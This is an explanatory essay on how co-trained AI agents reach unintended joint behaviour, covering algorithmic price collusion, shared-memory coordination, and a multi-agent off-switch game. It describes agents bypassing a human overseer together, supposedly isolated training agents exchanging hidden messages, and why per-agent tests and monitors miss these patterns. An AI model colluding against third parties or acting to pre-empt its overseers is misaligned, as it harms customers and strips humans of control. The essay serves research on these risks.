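# How AI agents optimised side by side reach joint behaviour nobody intended, and why it is hard to catch

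## What it means for AI systems to optimise against one another without people

When several AI systems each pursue their own goal in a shared setting, they can settle into a pattern that none of their designers asked for. Suppose two online shops sell the same product, and each lets a program set its prices, with the sole instruction to maximise that shop's profit. The programs try out prices, record what they earn and adjust. After a while both charge well above the competitive price and stay there, although the owners have never spoken and nobody told either program to keep prices high. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a survey from the Cooperative AI Foundation, reports that simulations have produced outcomes of this kind.

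An agent is an AI system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. The goal often takes the form of a reward, a number that scores how well the agent did. For the pricing programs, the reward is profit. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns by trial and error. It acts and receives a reward, and the training procedure makes actions that led to higher rewards more likely, regardless of why they did. If a high price is profitable only because the rival has also learned to charge one, training still reinforces the high price.

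In co-optimisation, several agents learn or adapt at once, and each is part of the others' environment. This can produce joint behaviour, a pattern in what the group does that nobody could see by examining one agent alone. For example, in 2011 two simple pricing bots on Amazon, each responding to the other's price, ended up pricing a biology textbook at $24 million. Hammond and colleagues recount the episode as harmless and funny.

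Two profit-seeking programs can have a reason to stop undercutting each other when they compete repeatedly. Suppose, with invented figures, that two shops each earn 10 a week when both charge a high price and 6 when both charge a low one. If only one charges the low price, it takes most of the customers and earns 14, while the other earns 2. In a single week, each shop earns more by charging the low price, whatever its rival does. Both charging low is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. But if the shops compete every week and each program responds to a price cut with low prices of its own, a shop that cuts its price gains 4 once and then earns 4 less each week for as long as the retaliation lasts. High prices can then be an equilibrium as well. These prices are called supracompetitive because they are above the level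 that one-shot competition would produce.

Learning programs will not necessarily find high prices just because such prices can hold. The weekly figures have the structure of the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, point out that agents which each optimise their own reward in such games frequently end in mutual defection, which for the shops would mean low prices. The existence of a profitable equilibrium is therefore not enough to support the worry about pricing programs without evidence that they reach it.

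Economists call it explicit collusion when rivals keep prices up by communicating and agreeing, and tacit collusion when they do so without communicating or agreeing. The two shops would be a case of tacit collusion. Hammond and colleagues doubt that this distinction will stay clear for AI agents, which can communicate in ways very unlike human speech. Two agents' behaviour can also be correlated without communication because of a common cause, as might happen if both shops rented the same program. And it is hard to say that simple trading algorithms intend to collude.

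### Three situations that are easy to confuse

People use the phrase "AI systems optimising against each other" for at least three different arrangements.

One way AI agents optimise against one another is by training together. Each agent updates its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, in response to what the others do, so the best action for any one agent changes as the others learn. The survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) describes this as learning in a non-stationary environment that the other learners create. Q-learning, a common reinforcement-learning method, provably reaches the best policy (the rule by which an agent picks its actions) for a lone agent under modest conditions. But Hammond and colleagues note that it can cycle and never settle when there are several agents whose interests partly conflict.

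The work of Weis and colleagues, most of them at Google, shows how a joint outcome can grow out of purely selfish rewards. Their agents played a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies drawn at random. It wasn't told which kind of opponent it faced, so it learned to work out the opponent's strategy during the game and respond with whatever scored highest. This flexibility made it exploitable, and a new agent trained against a frozen copy of it learned to extort it, steering it into cooperating on unequal terms. When the researchers set two such extorters against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and further training made that cooperation stable. In the full mixed population, the learning agents also ended up cooperating, but they fell back to mutual defection when the researchers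 removed the fixed strategies or told the agents whom they were facing. The researchers were hoping for cooperation, though they rewarded each agent only for its own score.

In a second arrangement, adaptation in use, the weights stay fixed and the agents adjust to one another through their memory or their context, the text and history that a model has in front of it when it acts. *Multi-agent In-context Coordination via Decentralized Memory Retrieval* (2025) describes a deliberate case, in which teams of game-playing agents improve at unfamiliar cooperative tasks within a few episodes by drawing on stored experience. It can also happen when nobody has set it up. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four language-model agents a short arithmetic task each and a small store for saving intermediate results. Two of the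 agents held halves of one calculation. In one run, one agent could work out the number 34 and another the number 39, and both had to report the product. All four agents shared the store, but no prompt mentioned other agents, and each agent had reason to think the store was for its own work.

Both agents reached the right answer in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 when a second researcher rebuilt the experiment independently. When each agent had a private store and everything else stayed the same, the figure was 0 of 50 in both versions. Not every model did this, since some never wrote down an intermediate result. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the behaviour depended on one ordinary instruction, "check your workspace again before submitting". Agents read one another's entries in all 50 runs with that instruction, but in only 1 without it. The tasks were tiny, and the agents may not have known that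 any other agent was there. Abrahamsson and colleagues note that their basic measure also counts accidental reads, as when an agent that had saved 52 found a neighbour's 77 under the same label, judged the stored value wrong and submitted 52 anyway.

In the remaining arrangement, the agents share weights. A developer runs many copies of one model in parallel and uses their combined results to update the single set of weights they share. *K-Myriad* (2026) calls parallel simulation of this general kind the most common set-up for reinforcement learning in practice. Its formal model treats the parallel environments as independent, so the copies need not interact directly, but they still affect one another through the update. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) reports this effect in a simulated hunt, where hunters with shared parameters learned more easily because an improvement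 found by one spread to the rest. Any other behaviour that earns reward, including a bad habit, would spread the same way. Independence can also fail in practice. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that were supposed to be isolated but found ways to exchange messages, and did so more often as one training run went on. Greenblatt (2026) puts the number of agents on one such message board at about 1,200.

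Real systems mix these arrangements. The agents in Weis and colleagues' work adapt quickly within a game through context and slowly across games through their weights, and their cooperation depends on both. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) presents a framework that runs both kinds of adaptation in a single loop.

### What "nobody intended it" can mean

In the weakest sense, joint behaviour is unintended if nobody wrote it into any agent's goal. This is true of nearly every case of interest, because designers usually start with a goal for the whole system and then have to give each agent its own. *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) argues that this typically involves two approximations, one in splitting the global goal into local ones and another in building a policy for each local goal. Even if the original goal was perfect, the local goals together may no longer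 express it, so every agent can meet its own specification while the group does something else. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion among language models, similarly reports from earlier work that coordination and correlated failures can emerge even when each agent complies locally.

A stronger reading is that nobody could reasonably have foreseen or prevented the outcome, and the three arrangements differ on this point. When one laboratory trains agents together, it picks the rewards and the opponents, and it can rerun the training with one thing changed to find out which choice produced the pattern, as the Google team did by revealing the opponents' identities. When two rival shops' programs keep learning in the live market, they are also training together, but neither owner can rerun the other's program.

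When agents adapt during use, the developers of the models may not know that their agents will share a setting. The pattern is held in a store or a conversation history, so testing either model alone could miss it, and wiping the store may remove it. The cause can be a decision that seemed routine. For example, someone who instructs an agent to check the workspace again is probably trying to catch careless mistakes, and would not expect the instruction to open a channel between agents.

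The excuse that nobody intended the joint behaviour is weakest when the agents share weights, because a single organisation sets the reward, runs the infrastructure and applies the updates. Clearing out a channel that the copies have used does not undo what training has already strengthened in the weights, so the next batch of copies may look for another. Even if nobody intended the behaviour, somebody may still have had a duty to check for it.

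### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort multi-agent failures by two things, the agents' objectives and whether people want the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure among agents that share a goal. The survey's example is an experiment in which two language models had to make way for emergency vehicles. One had been trained on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right, and the other on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Each convention is sound on its own, but the two are incompatible. The pair failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while models without this training failed in 2.

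In the survey's broad sense, conflict is any outcome among agents with partly different interests where some could have done better without making others worse off. The standard example is overuse of a common resource. In a benchmark called GovSim, 15 language models managed shared fishing grounds, pastures and pollution limits, and even the most advanced prevented collapse in only 54% of cases. Those models date from 2024, so the figure should not be taken as a measure of current ones. The mechanism depends less on when the models were built. In related work on such dilemmas, once one agent takes too much, others often respond by taking more.

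Collusion is cooperation that people did not want, usually at the expense of a third party. The two shops are an example, with their customers as the third party. The survey stresses that agents can collude without their developers intending it, because the agents may learn that colluding benefits them.

The survey lists seven risk factors for these failures. Agents may hold different information, or belong to networks where a small change spreads widely. Selection by training or the market may favour bad dispositions. Agents that adapt to one another can set off feedback loops. They may be unable to make believable commitments, or may make dangerous ones. A group may acquire abilities or goals that no member has, and many connected agents create new openings for attack. The Cooperative AI Foundation said in *New Report*, its short announcement of the survey in February 2025, that most of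 these dynamics had not yet emerged, but that judgement was soon out of date.

Whether coordination counts as collusion depends on whether one thinks the agents ought to be competing. People want agents that share a fishery to hold back for mutual benefit, but worry when agents that set prices do the same. *Institutional AI* lists the boundary between harmful collusion and beneficial cooperation among the field's open problems. Much unplanned coordination is harmless or useful. For example, the agents that found each other's numbers in the shared store got their sums right, which they could not have done alone. OpenAI also describes communication between agents as unproblematic in itself, since it deploys systems in which agents communicate by design.

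### Where the people are

A person is in the loop if an action takes effect only after they approve it, on the loop if they watch and can intervene, and out of the loop if they do neither. These terms are unclear unless the loop is specified. For example, *Principles into Practice*, a text on military AI, puts a pilot who fires an AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile, in the loop for the launch but out of the loop for the guidance that takes the missile to its target.

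A person may be present or absent at four points in the use of AI agents. The first is setting the reward. Somebody nearly always does this, so "without people" rarely means no people at all. The software company Red Hat's guide *Classifying human AI agent interaction* places such preparation before the loop. The second is watching the training, where a person might notice that prices have begun to climb. The third is approving actions. A shop could require a manager to sign off on every price change, but it would lose much of the speed it bought the program for. The fourth is reading the logs afterwards, which the guide places behind the loop.

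A person at one of these points does not necessarily have control. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. The operators were on the loop and had one minute to override the system, but according to Hammond and colleagues they decided to trust it. In the original version of the shared-store experiment, a second model rated every step for an operator, who could have stopped any run. The model raised no alerts, and there was nothing dangerous to report, but the agents still used one another's results.

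Which loop a person is in matters even more when there are several agents. Suppose each shop employs a manager who approves every price. Each manager sees one price at a time, and each price looks sensible given what the rival is charging. Although each program has a manager in its loop, nobody oversees how the two programs behave together.

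## How theory explains joint strategies that nobody chose

Two pricing programs can reach high prices in several ways. They may punish each other's price cuts, or both may learn a wrong estimate of how much a price cut earns. Prices can even end up high when one program adapts sensibly to a rival whose prices don't respond to anything. A small table of profits illustrates most of these cases. The figures are again invented, and they differ a little from the earlier ones because a program that undercuts its rival now takes the whole market.

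| | Rival charges High | Rival charges Low |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller charges High** | 10 | 0 |
| **Seller charges Low** | 15 | 6 |

Each entry is the weekly profit of the seller on the left. That seller earns more by charging Low whatever the rival does, making 15 instead of 10 if the rival charges High and 6 instead of 0 if the rival charges Low, so Low is a dominant strategy. As in the earlier example, the only Nash equilibrium of a single week is for both sellers to charge Low.

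### Threats

Now suppose the sellers compete every week, with no known last week, and each sees what the other charged. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of a profit of 1 next week. It lies between 0 and 1, and is close to 1 for a patient seller. One possible strategy is to charge High until someone undercuts, then charge Low for ever.

If both sellers follow it, each earns 10 every week, which is worth

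10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10/(1 − δ).

A seller that undercuts earns 15 once and 6 a week from then on, which is worth

15 + 6δ/(1 − δ).

High prices hold if undercutting does not pay:

10/(1 − δ) ≥ 15 + 6δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 10 ≥ 15 − 9δ, so δ ≥ 5/9. The threat is also credible, because once both sellers charge Low, a seller that returned to High alone would earn 0 instead of 6.

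A firm that changes its prices weekly hardly discounts next week's profit, so its δ easily exceeds 5/9. The punishment can also be temporary. Two weeks of Low followed by a return to High is enough if δ is above about 0.72. If both sellers knew which week was the last, they could not sustain High, because no punishment could follow that week. Both would charge Low in that week, then by the same reasoning in the week before, and so on back to the start.

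Game theorists call the general version of this argument the folk theorem. *A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly* (Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria, 2025) summarises a 1986 version by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin, in which many different outcomes can be self-sustaining if firms care enough about the future and can observe one another's behaviour. For pricing games, *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) describes these outcomes as all pairs of prices that give each seller at least its competitive profit.

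In the table the competitive profit is 6, and many arrangements would earn both sellers more than that. For example, they could take turns, with one charging Low and earning 15 while the other charges High and earns nothing. Each would average 7.5 a week, and the threat of charging Low for ever would sustain this arrangement if δ were at least 2/3. Charging Low every week is also an equilibrium. The folk theorem therefore explains how high prices are possible, but it rules out very few other outcomes.

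The theory also leaves open whether learning programs would ever find such strategies, as Pai and colleagues stress. A program can carry out a threat only if its price depends on what its rival did before. It would have to learn by trial and error that low prices follow a price cut, which it could do only if its rival was already punishing price cuts. In simulations by Calvano and colleagues, pricing programs nevertheless learned to punish price cuts.

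### Learning the wrong lesson together

Suppose instead that each program tracks only the average profit it has earned at each of two prices. It charges the price with the higher average and occasionally tests the other. It ignores the rival's price, so it cannot threaten the rival.

Both programs start at High. If they happen to test Low in the same weeks, each records 6 for Low against 10 for High, and both stay at High. If they test Low in different weeks, each records 15 for Low, and both switch to Low. Once both are at Low, a program that tests High alone earns nothing, so they remain there.

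To find the threshold between these two cases, suppose that a share c of each seller's tests coincides with a test by the rival. The average profit recorded for Low is then 15(1 − c) + 6c, or 15 − 9c. If tests are rare, High still averages about 10, so the programs stay at High when c is above 5/9. This is the same threshold as with threats because undercutting again earns a blend of 15 and 6, although the 6 now comes from tests coinciding in the same week rather than from the rival's response in later weeks.

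Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, showed that a standard method can make independent programs test prices at the same moments. The method, called the upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB), scores each price by adding its average profit so far to a bonus of √(2 ln t / n), where t is the current period and n is the number of times the program has tried that price. The bonus is larger for prices with fewer trials. The program charges the price with the highest score, choosing at random only to break ties.

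Hansen and colleagues proved a result for two sellers with two prices, profits ordered as in the table and no random variation in demand. If both use UCB, they charge the same price in every period from the third onwards, and the fraction of periods in which they charge Low tends to zero. Each program tries each price once in the first two periods. Both then have recorded profits of 10 for High and 6 for Low if their choices matched, or 0 for High and 15 for Low if their choices were opposite. Because their records are identical in either case, they make the same next choice, earn the same profit and continue to match. From then on, High always earns each program 10 and Low earns 6, so even if the first two periods favoured Low, High eventually has the higher average profit.

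Real demand is noisy, so the researchers also ran simulations with random variation in profits. Two sellers chose among 91 prices between $0.10 and $1.00 for two million periods. The competitive price was $0.40 and the monopoly price $0.80. The median long-run price was $0.47 with the most noise and $0.75 with the least. The sellers' prices were within a cent of each other in 3% of the noisiest runs and 69% of the least noisy. Noise makes the programs' records differ, so a seller that tries High is usually alone in doing so and does badly. The researchers have not settled how much noise it takes to break the pattern.

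With many prices to choose from, the mistake is misjudging how much demand falls when the price rises. In these simulations, a seller's demand was 0.48, minus 0.9 times its own price, plus 0.6 times its rival's. In an online appendix, Hansen and colleagues work out what a seller that ignores its rival would conclude. If the two prices have always moved together, raising the price by a dollar seems to reduce demand by only 0.3 units rather than 0.9. The seller would then set its price at 0.48/(2 × 0.3), or $0.80, which is the monopoly price. If past prices were uncorrelated, the seller estimates the 0.9 correctly and both sellers end up at $0.40. The researchers call this intuition incomplete because the algorithms themselves produce the correlation. Their theorem accounts for the correlation only in the case without noise.

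When they replaced UCB with a rule that picked a random price 1% of the time, prices settled at about $0.41 or $0.42 regardless of the noise. This fits the idea that independent tests bring prices down, though that isn't always true.

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) found that Q-learning programs that test actions randomly and independently could still cooperate most of the time. After each action, these programs update only their estimate for that action, moving it a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest result. The random testers in Hansen and colleagues' simulations instead averaged over their whole history, which may be why they behaved differently.

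In terms of the table, suppose both programs are charging High. Each occasionally tests Low alone and does well, so its estimate for Low rises. Eventually one program's estimate for Low overtakes its estimate for High, and it switches. The other now earns nothing at High, so it lowers its estimate for High and soon switches too. With both at Low, their estimates for Low fall. Their estimates for High barely change, because neither program charges High often enough to update them, so they still reflect the weeks when both charged High. Soon each program's estimate for High exceeds its estimate for Low, and both return to High at nearly the same time, so neither learns how badly High does when only one seller charges it.

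Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The programs keep no record of past play, so the cycle is not retaliation. The two researchers worked out when the cycle can last in a family of prisoner's dilemmas, where a number g, between 1 and 2, measures how attractive joint cooperation is. If the share of random moves is at least 1 − √((2 − g)/g), the programs always end in mutual defection. Below that level, some starting estimates lead to a state in which they cooperate at least half the time. If a lone High seller earned 1 instead of 0, the game in the table would, after rescaling, belong to this family with g = 9/7, and the threshold would be about 25%. Researchers usually set the share of random moves at 10% or less.

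The proof covers only a smooth approximation of step-by-step learning, and it assumes that both programs start from the same estimates. If their starting estimates differ, the system can be chaotic, although its average behaviour in simulations is similar. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) extends the analysis to programs that explore at different rates, but uses numerical simulation rather than proof.

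The analysis also suggests a remedy. Coupling arises because the two estimates update at different speeds, but a program could update both each week if it could calculate what the other price would have earned against the rival's actual price. It would then compare 15 with 10 when the rival charged High, and 6 with 0 when the rival charged Low. Banchio and Mantegazza proved that a program that updates all its estimates this way learns the dominant strategy if there is one, whatever algorithms its opponents use.

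### High prices without threats or mistakes

One way to define a well-designed program is by its regret, meaning how much more it would have earned with another choice, given what the others did. If a no-regret algorithm's average profit falls short of what the best single fixed price would have earned, the gap shrinks towards zero over time. In the two-price table, such a program must end up charging Low nearly all the time, because High always earns it at least 5 less. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that this safeguard against high prices can fail when sellers have more prices to choose from.

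In their main model, two sellers with no costs face a fixed total demand of 1. They choose prices from 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1, where k is at least 20. The cheaper seller takes all the demand, and equal prices split it. A monopolist would charge 1, while no equilibrium of a single round includes a price above 2/k. One seller, the leader, commits to any no-regret algorithm, and the other, the follower, then uses any pricing policy that earns it at least as much as choosing prices uniformly at random. Each seller can see the probabilities with which the other chose its prices.

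Under these assumptions, over a long enough run, both sellers earn at least a constant fraction of monopoly revenue, and the average price buyers pay is at least a constant fraction of the monopoly price. These fractions don't shrink as k grows, even though the competitive price falls towards zero. The researchers proved a similar result for a smoother market in which the higher-priced seller keeps some customers, provided customers are sensitive enough to price.

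To see why, suppose the ladder is very fine and the follower picks its price at random, with every price between 0 and 1 equally likely. A leader that charges p makes the sale with probability 1 − p, so it earns p(1 − p) on average, which is highest when p is 1/2. A price near zero would win almost every sale but earn almost nothing. The leader learns to charge about 1/2, and the follower sells whenever its price is lower. Buyers pay 3/8 of the monopoly price on average, even though the follower reacts to nothing and the leader is earning as much as it can.

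A follower that chooses its fixed mix of prices well can push the average price to roughly 2/e (74%) of the monopoly level, with the revenue split about equally. That figure comes from numerical calculations for k up to 200. The proof guarantees the follower only about 1% of monopoly revenue, so the claim that prices come close to monopoly levels rests more on the calculations than on the theorem.

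The leader has little reason to replace its algorithm, since it profits too. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also showed that the order of moves is not essential. They used a stricter kind of learner, one with no swap regret, which could not have gained noticeably by replacing every use of one price with another. This learner and a suitable fixed mix of prices form an approximate Nash equilibrium in the choice of algorithms, so neither seller could do much better with any other program.

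This complicates the usual definition of collusion. Many economists, including Pai and colleagues, use the word only when a scheme of rewards and punishments keeps prices up, and attribute other high prices to somebody's failure to optimise. In this equilibrium, both sellers optimise and neither program contains an explicit threat, so Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest that the definition may need to be wider. A defender of the old definition could reply that the learner would gradually lower its prices if its rival kept prices low, which gives the rival a reason to keep them up. But ordinary learning produces that reaction, so a ban on programs that punish price cuts could cover it only by also prohibiting a great deal of harmless adaptation.

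The outcome also depends on which two programs compete. When both sellers use common no-regret methods that favour whichever price has done best on average so far, prices in the main model become competitive. The same program can therefore lead to competitive prices against a copy of itself but support high prices against a rival that never adapts.

### Why a group can lack its members' good properties

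The same problem affects properties that people want for safety, such as corrigibility. An agent is corrigible if it accepts human correction, including being switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, models a single agent that is unsure whether an action would do good or harm. The agent can act at once, wait for a human decision or switch itself off. If the human reliably allows good actions and blocks harmful ones, waiting is never worse for the agent than the other two options.

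*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) extends the model to several agents under one human and analyses the two-agent case in detail. Everyone receives the same actual payoff, but the agents may hold different beliefs about what it will be. The human knows the true payoffs and usually picks better options, but makes mistakes at a rate that depends on a parameter β. An agent is individually corrigible if it is willing to wait when the other agent is off. The group is corrigible if waiting together is a Nash equilibrium and if, in every equilibrium without randomisation, no agent prefers acting or switching off to waiting.

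They showed that a single agent whose belief about the payoff follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ is corrigible exactly when μ lies between −σ²/2β and σ²/2β. That is, it defers to the human if it is unsure enough, given how often the human errs.

Their main example is a firm with two advertising campaigns, each run by one agent. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget, and the joint payoff is 0.4 times the first campaign's payoff plus 0.6 times the second's. Each agent expects 0.48 from its own campaign and −0.48 from the other. When σ and β are both 1, the limit for deferring is 0.5, so each agent is just within it. The table gives the agents' expected payoffs, with agent 1's first.

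| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 is off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Each agent would wait if the other were off, since 0.49 is more than 0.48. But if agent 2 acts or waits, agent 1 does better by acting, and agent 2's best response is then to act too. In the only equilibrium without randomisation, both agents bypass the manager. If an agent waits, the manager can run the other campaign alone, which the agent expects to lose money, and acting first prevents this. Both agents expect to do worse than if they had both waited, just as both sellers do worse at Low.

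The failure comes from how the two actions combine. Agrawal and colleagues proved that individually corrigible agents always form a corrigible group if the joint payoff is the sum of the separate ones, because each agent's action then adds the same amount whatever the other does. A small departure from this sum can be enough to cause the failure. If acting together brings an extra 0.15, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own action expects to add 0.55 when the other acts, which is over the limit of 0.5.

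An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues has a simpler example with invented payoffs, in which two countries' cyber-defence agents detect the same threat. Each agent would defer to its government if the other were switched off. When both are on, there are two equilibria. Either both wait and get 6 each, or both act and get 3 each. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

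These results show what can happen in a simple model where agents move at the same time, cannot communicate, do not revise their beliefs and are assumed to be able to bypass the human. The margins in the advertising example are very thin. Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure under many other ways of combining payoffs, and consider it the norm. The one earlier model they know of is in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* by Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025). That paper gives agents a standing option to ask for supervision and derives what a defending agent must believe about the game and about human rationality to stay corrigible against an adversary. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation in August 2026, Anderson argues more broadly that many safety properties fail to carry over from agents to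 groups. The theorem supports this for corrigibility, but other properties need their own evidence.

### What an observer would see

All the pricing mechanisms can produce high prices, so high prices alone cannot show which one caused them. An experimenter could learn more by forcing one seller to charge Low for a week. If the threat of punishment is keeping prices high, the rival cuts its own price the next week, and both sellers later return to High if the punishment is short. A UCB program does not observe the cut. It records one week without profit at High, which hardly changes an average built up over thousands of weeks, so it keeps pricing as before. A seller with a fixed mix of prices does not respond.

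Spontaneous coupling is harder to distinguish from punishment. A Q-learning program that earns nothing at High lowers its estimate for High, and if that estimate was already close to its estimate for Low, it switches to Low. Both sellers later drift back to High. On a price chart this would look like retaliation followed by forgiveness. Banchio and Mantegazza consider the outcomes indistinguishable from those of a market where sellers collude through rewards and punishments but monitor each other imperfectly.

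Someone with access to the programs could distinguish threats from coupling by setting δ, the weight on future profits, to zero. Threats would then stop working, since δ would be below 5/9. Coupling can survive, as it did in a pricing example from Banchio and Mantegazza in which the programs gave the future no weight. Letting the programs calculate what other prices would have earned should end coupling. It would not remove the high prices in Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' model, where the learner already has that information. An audit of regret that covered only that learner would also miss it, although an audit would flag two sellers who both stayed at High in the two-price table.

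An outsider with only market data has less to go on, but could check one prediction from the work of Hansen and colleagues, that prices should be higher and more closely matched where demand is steadier.

A corrigibility test that ran each advertising agent with the other switched off would show it waiting every time. The failure would appear only when both agents ran together. In the cyber-defence example, even a joint test could mislead, because the same two agents might wait in one run and act in the next if their expectations of each other had changed.

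## Pricing algorithms that learn by trial and error in simulated markets

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let pricing programs compete in a simulated market to see whether the programs would learn to collude. Once prices had settled, the researchers forced one program to undercut the other and watched the response. In most later simulations, researchers have either varied this design or disputed what the experiment showed.

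### How Q-learning works

The programs used Q-learning, in which each program keeps a table with a row for each situation it can be in, called a state, and a column for each price it can charge. The entry Q(s, a) is its current estimate of the total discounted profit from charging price a in state s and then always choosing the price that looks best. In the main experiment, the state is the two sellers' prices in the previous period, so a program can respond to a price cut.

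After each period the program changes a single entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the state at the start of the period, a is the price the program charged and π is the profit it earned. The new state is s′, and max Q(s′, a′) is the largest entry in that state's row, where a′ can be any possible next price. As before, δ is the discount factor. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards the new evidence.

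*Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022), a critique of this work, simplifies the market to two prices, the competitive price of 1.47 (Low) and the monopoly price of 1.93 (High). The table shows the profits of the seller on the left, multiplied by 100 and rounded. The products differ somewhat, so a seller that charges High while its rival charges Low keeps some customers.

| | Rival charges High | Rival charges Low |
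|---|---|---|
| **Seller charges High** | 34 | 12 |
| **Seller charges Low** | 37 | 22 |

Let δ be 0.95 and α be 0.15, as in the main experiment. The starting entries assume that the rival will always price at random. Low would then earn 29.5 a period on average, which is worth 29.5/(1 − 0.95) = 590 in total, and High would be worth 460. Suppose both sellers charged High last period, and the program now tries Low while its rival stays at High. It earns 37, and the largest entry in the new state's row is still 590. The entry for undercutting becomes

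0.85 × 590 + 0.15 × (37 + 0.95 × 590) = 591.1.

So undercutting looks slightly better than before. But the program can also learn that a price cut reduces later profits, because the update includes the value of the next state. Suppose that, much later in the run, the rival responds to a cut with one period at Low, after which both sellers return to High for good. Charging High for ever is worth 34/0.05 = 680. The state that follows a cut is worth 22 + 0.95 × 680 = 668, so the cut itself is worth 37 + 0.95 × 668 = 671.6. Repeated updates would pull the entry for undercutting towards 671.6 and the entry for High towards 680, and the program would stay at High without anyone having programmed in anything about retaliation.

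The program picks a random price with probability ε to test prices that currently look bad. Otherwise, it picks the price with the largest entry. Calvano and colleagues set ε = e^(−βt), where t is the period and β was 0.000004 in the main experiment. The share of prices chosen at random therefore starts at 100% and falls to about two-thirds after 100,000 periods and about 2% after a million.

### Two programs in a simulated market

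The main experiment had two sellers, each with a cost of 1 per unit. Seller 1's sales followed a standard formula called logit demand:

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/μ) / [e^((2 − p₁)/μ) + e^((2 − p₂)/μ) + 1]

The prices are p₁ and p₂, the 2 is the quality of each product, and the final 1 represents people who buy from neither seller. The number μ, set at 1/4, measures how different the products seem to buyers. When μ is small, a slight difference in price leads many customers to switch sellers.

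Each program chose from 15 evenly spaced prices between 1.43, just below the competitive price, and 1.97, just above the monopoly price. Its table had 3,375 entries, one for each combination of the 225 possible pairs of past prices and the 15 prices it could choose next. Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of α and β, with 1,000 runs of each. A run ended when neither program's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 periods. Nearly all runs reached that point, taking from about 400,000 to several million periods.

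To measure the outcome, the researchers used the profit gain,

Δ = (average profit at the end − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 if the sellers earn competitive profits and 1 if they earn as much as a monopolist would. It ranged from 70% to 90% across the combinations and averaged 85% in the main experiment. The exact competitive price was not on the list, so even sellers that competed as hard as the list allowed could show a gain of about 12%.

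The programs reached high profits in various ways. Both settled on the same constant price in only 28% of the runs. In another 37% they settled on two different constant prices, and in the rest their prices repeated in a cycle, usually two periods long.

When the researchers removed the conditions that make threats work, the programs in this market priced roughly competitively. Lowering δ to 0.35, so that future losses counted for little, reduced the gain to 16%. The gain rose a little at still lower values, probably because δ also affects how fast the table changes. Programs with no memory of past prices earned only slightly more than the price list alone would explain.

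### The forced price cut

High prices in a simulation may only mean that the programs have learned badly. In earlier work by the computer scientists Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak, Q-learning sellers held back output, which raises prices. They held back even more when they had no memory and gave the future no weight, and so could not have been deterring anyone. Calvano and colleagues suspect that those programs had failed to learn the best strategy. A firm would probably soon replace a program that missed easy profits, and prices would fall. But if a rival's retaliation makes undercutting unprofitable, a firm gains nothing by switching to a program that undercuts. The response to a price cut is therefore better evidence than the price itself of whether high prices would last.

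For the test, the researchers waited until a run had settled, then made one program charge the price that would earn it the most against its rival's current price. They did this for a single period, after which both programs went back to following their tables.

After one seller was forced to cut its price, the rival cut its own in the next period. Prices then rose gradually, and in most cases the punishment ended after five to seven periods. For instance, when both sellers had been charging 1.78, the rival dropped to about 1.54, however large the forced cut had been. The seller that undercut lost 3–4% of its discounted profit on average, and undercutting was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. The punishment could have been harsher, since prices stayed well above the competitive level. Textbook models often assume that sellers respond to a cut by charging a low price forever, but the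 researchers never saw this strategy. With so much random experimentation, two programs using it would soon have become stuck at low prices.

When the researchers forced one program to make a small price cut, both programs then went lower still before prices recovered. A stable system might also return to its old prices, but stability alone would not explain this further drop. The program that had been forced to cut also kept its price low in the next period, although its rival's last price had been high. This makes sense if its table already reflected the coming punishment.

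den Boer and colleagues object that the same pattern can come from strategies that are not in equilibrium. In their two-price example, seller A always charges High, except that it charges Low for one more period after undercutting. Seller B also charges High, except in the period after A undercuts. If A cuts its price, both charge Low in the next period and then return to High, and A loses money overall. But A never punishes B, so B could undercut A whenever it liked. Forcing B to make the cut would reveal this, but averages over many runs could hide such one-sided cases.

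In one set of simulations with two possible prices, about 43% of runs ended with a pair of strategies that formed an equilibrium and included a punishment. Both sellers ended up charging the high price about 75% of the time, so a good share of the high prices had some other explanation.

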